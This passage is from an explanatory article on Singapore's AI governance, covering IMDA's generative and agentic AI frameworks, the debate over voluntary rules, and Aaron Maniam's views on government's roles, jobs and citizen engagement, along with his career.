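The 2024 framework has nine dimensions. Five concern how companies build, check and protect a model: its training data, good practice in developing and deploying it, testing, security, and research on safety and alignment. The other four are accountability, the reporting of incidents, content provenance and the use of AI for the public good. Some of these deal with problems that hardly arose with a bank's lending model. For example, a company that offers a chatbot has often bought the underlying model from another firm, so IMDA wanted each party to bear responsibility according to how much it controls. Content provenance means marking AI-generated material so that people can tell where it came from.

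In January 2026 IMDA followed this with a framework for agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence, such as updating a customer database or making a payment. IMDA advises companies to limit in advance what an agent can do and which tools and data it can access. It also advises them to make specific people accountable for the agent, test and monitor it, and inform and train its users.

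This partly fills the original framework's gap on systems that are both dangerous and too fast for people to check. A company can now follow advice to block an agent's most dangerous actions, or require a person's approval for them, and let the rest run, but it still decides which actions are dangerous.

The ministry's agencies also set up testing and accreditation schemes in 2025 and 2026. In the first, the Global AI Assurance Pilot of February 2025, IMDA and the Foundation paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Using outside testers was a change from AI Verify, under which organisations tested their own systems.

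### Should the rules be binding?

Both new frameworks are voluntary. Critics think that existing law plus guidance may not cover the riskier uses of AI. If a bank's model unfairly rejects someone's loan application, for example, ignoring the framework is not itself illegal, so the applicant has to find a law that applies. Legislators wrote most such laws with human decisions in mind. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets binding duties for credit scoring and other uses it classes as high-risk.

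The government replies that early legislation would be hard to enforce, and that it can fill gaps in existing law as they appear. In October 2024, for instance, Parliament banned realistic fake content showing election candidates saying or doing things they didn't, and the ban was in place for the May 2025 general election.

That is decent evidence that Parliament can patch the law quickly when a harm is specific and easy to see. It is less reassuring about lending or recruitment, where people may never learn that a model's output led to unfair treatment. If nobody notices a gap in the law, Parliament can't fix it, so the government's reply is weakest for some of the uses that worry critics most.

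Voluntary guidance doesn't necessarily make things simple for companies either. *AI and the Future of Governance*, a newsletter from Deloitte's think tank Center for the Edge, describes the number of AI frameworks as "mind-boggling" and suggests that industry is no clearer about the right approach. Its author, Michelle Khoo, also announced another framework in it, for accountants. She had joined a series of roundtables with technology companies, lawyers and regulators, which she found valuable, though some ended without clear conclusions.

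### Regulator, enabler and user

Khoo's newsletter also contains an interview with Maniam that includes his most direct known comments on AI. It is undated but introduces him as a fellow at Oxford, so it appeared after he had left the ministry. He may have recorded it earlier, but he mentions ChatGPT, so he did not record it before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

He said governments have to balance three roles. As regulators they reduce technology's harms, as enablers they help people take up its opportunities, and as users they should use it well themselves. He compared the infrastructure beneath digital services to older public goods such as roads and lighthouses. He thought that if governments provide this infrastructure and maintain standards, private firms can do "some amount of self-policing and self-regulation". He also said citizens must understand technology well enough to make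 discerning decisions.

This is close to Singapore's policy, which leaves much of the checking to companies while the ministry runs digital skills programmes. But Maniam attached conditions to self-regulation and didn't specify whether the standards should be law, so his views don't fully support either side in the dispute over voluntary rules.

The literacy condition is also harder to meet than it sounds. People can learn to distrust a chatbot's answer, but a job applicant may not know that software rejected them. For such decisions, public literacy is a poor substitute for someone with the power to inspect the system.

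His third role goes beyond the original AI framework, which didn't cover the government's own use of AI. Maniam treated that use as part of the same question. The ministry has since gained a Deputy Secretary for digital government, which moves it in this direction, at least on paper.

He was hopeful about jobs. He said that if AI replaces people, less skilled workers will lose their jobs first and inequality will grow, but he thought it "equally plausible" that AI would augment workers, making them better at their jobs. He presented this as a possibility rather than a forecast and offered no evidence for it. He may also have been too confident about which workers would lose out. In a Straits Times commentary, *Singapore’s AI push needs a defensive shield to protect workers*, Khanna (2026) warns that some professionals could lose their jobs or income to AI.

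Maniam expected that even if AI mostly augmented people, the adjustment would take time and a great deal of effort. He wanted incentives for workers to train and for companies to make room for training. He thought people paid too much attention to businesses as innovators and too little to their social function as employers. He also thought governments should support those who lose most from technology while they learn new skills, using what he called "redistributed transfers" to share the gains.

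Singapore already does some of this. Since April 2025 it has paid up to S$6,000 over six months to eligible jobseekers who lost their jobs involuntarily. Khanna wants it to add wage insurance, which typically tops up the pay of people who have to take lower-paid jobs, and contrasts this "defensive" measure with the tax incentives and training in the 2026 budget. Maniam's principle could justify either scheme. It sounds more ambitious than current policy, but he named no scheme or amount, so it's hard to tell how much further he would go.

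### When officials or citizens are unwilling

Maniam's 2025 essay on public engagement appeared in two versions. One is in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a Canadian collection from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. The other, *Varieties of Engagement in Government Citizen Interactions*, is in *Ethos*, Singapore's civil service journal. Maniam asks why some attempts to involve citizens in policy succeed while others fail or never begin. His explanation is based on whether the individuals concerned want to take part, and he uses this to distinguish four types of engagement.

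| | Willing citizens and groups | Unwilling citizens and groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Willing officials** | Type I: real deliberation, from which both sides learn | Type III: staged town halls with questions set in advance |
| **Unwilling officials** | Type II: grassroots movements without official backing | Type IV: projects that end early or never start |

He thinks the two sides tend towards the fourth type. When neither knows the other's motives, each may find it safest to assume the other is unwilling. Both then hold back, and neither gains by being the only one to try. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

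Maniam doesn't set out what each side would gain or lose, but the remedy depends on this. If both sides would prefer to deliberate as long as the other is sincere, real deliberation is an equilibrium too, and building trust may be enough to reach it. But if officials do better by holding back no matter what citizens do, trust alone won't change their behaviour. They would need a binding commitment or the prospect of dealing with the same people repeatedly. Maniam recommends all of these, along with regular meetings and more openness about what a policy is for.

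He is wary of relying on technology to fix the problem. He cites Conway's law, the observation that organisations design systems that copy their own communication patterns. A hierarchical agency that adopts new tools may therefore become more hierarchical, and an unwilling group may become less willing if it fears for its privacy.

He thinks AI is most useful where both sides are already willing. It could translate in real time, summarise expert evidence and points of agreement, or put opening questions to groups when there are too many for human facilitators. In Ethos he adds that it might mediate between participants who disagree. His most concrete example is FGD Assist, a Singaporean tool that transcribes focus groups. He reports that participants feel more comfortable when a machine records them neutrally, and that agencies can give their note-takers other work.

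Maniam gives weaker evidence that technology might win over sceptical officials. His example is an experiment in southern Chile in which people in six cities played the role of advisers on air pollution. The experiment was designed to learn how affected residents saw the problem, so it can't show that reluctant officials change their minds.

For reluctant citizens, he cites a German study in which researchers used Facebook to invite people to 16 town halls on Zoom. Each politician held two and made an active case for democracy in one, chosen at random. This design can measure the effect of the politician's argument, but only on people who were already willing to attend.

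The essay is franker about officials' reluctance than government publications on engagement tend to be. In the Canadian version, Maniam quotes a "Singaporean politician", identified in Ethos only as "a politician", who felt "once bitten, twice shy" after participants' demands at an earlier exercise had spiralled. He also remarks, only in the Canadian version, that not all public agencies are willing to share information about the intent behind their policies. The Ethos version, for civil servants, is milder on these points, but only it includes his suggestion that successful public participation may be the exception among countries and not a growing trend.

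One of his examples of willingness on both sides was Project Sunlight, an alliance of government, community groups and technology companies against online harms, especially those aimed at women and girls. His old ministry launched it in July 2021, while he was a Deputy Secretary there, but he doesn't mention any role of his own in it.

Singapore has since tried something similar with AI policy. According to the Institute of Policy Studies' *IPS Update* (2026), 51 citizens presented 17 proposals on AI and the creative industries in August 2026, at the last of four workshops. The proposals included content labels, a collective licence, and ethical and legal frameworks. Tan Kiat How, the former head of IMDA and now a junior minister at the digital ministry, gave the citizens feedback. The exercise belongs to Maniam's first type or his third, depending largely on whether the government was open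 to changing its plans, which a minister's attendance can't establish.

### His posts since leaving the ministry

Maniam now works for the institute that ran those workshops with REACH, the government's feedback unit, though the institute's account of them doesn't mention him. According to his National University of Singapore profile, he is Deputy Director of the Institute of Policy Studies, a think tank within the university, and Professor in Practice at the university's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. From 2023 to 2026 he was Fellow of Practice and Director of Digital Transformation Education at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government.

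He is now in Singapore, as the World Economic Forum states, although his staff page at the Blavatnik School of Government still describes his Oxford job as current. The university profile gives an end date for that job, and a speaker biography for FWD50, a digital government conference, lists Oxford before his present post. He is still connected to Oxford as Associate Faculty, a position for former full-time staff.

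He moved at some point in 2026. That year, while the Blavatnik School of Government still described him as its Fellow of Practice, he spoke to the New Zealand Herald about Singapore's economic success. Another Oxford listing credits the interview to the New Zealand Listener. The article discussed whether New Zealand could become the "Singapore of the South Pacific" and how cuts to its public service related to that.

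He also belongs to the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, and University of Oxford's *Dr Aaron Maniam* lists him as Senior Fellow for Advanced AI at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels. The centre says he advises on how governments adopt and regulate new technologies and plan for long-term change. He co-chairs the OECD's expert group on strategic foresight and a World Economic Forum council on government technology and public digital infrastructure. While he was at Oxford, the Blavatnik School of Government announced that he had joined a British government panel on a new "digital centre of government".

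None of these is a policymaking post in Singapore's government, but he kept some ties to it. He became a fellow of the Civil Service College in 2024. In January 2025 he spoke on a panel about the community and the state at the Institute of Policy Studies' annual conference (Kaur, 2025, in *Singapore Perspectives 2025*).
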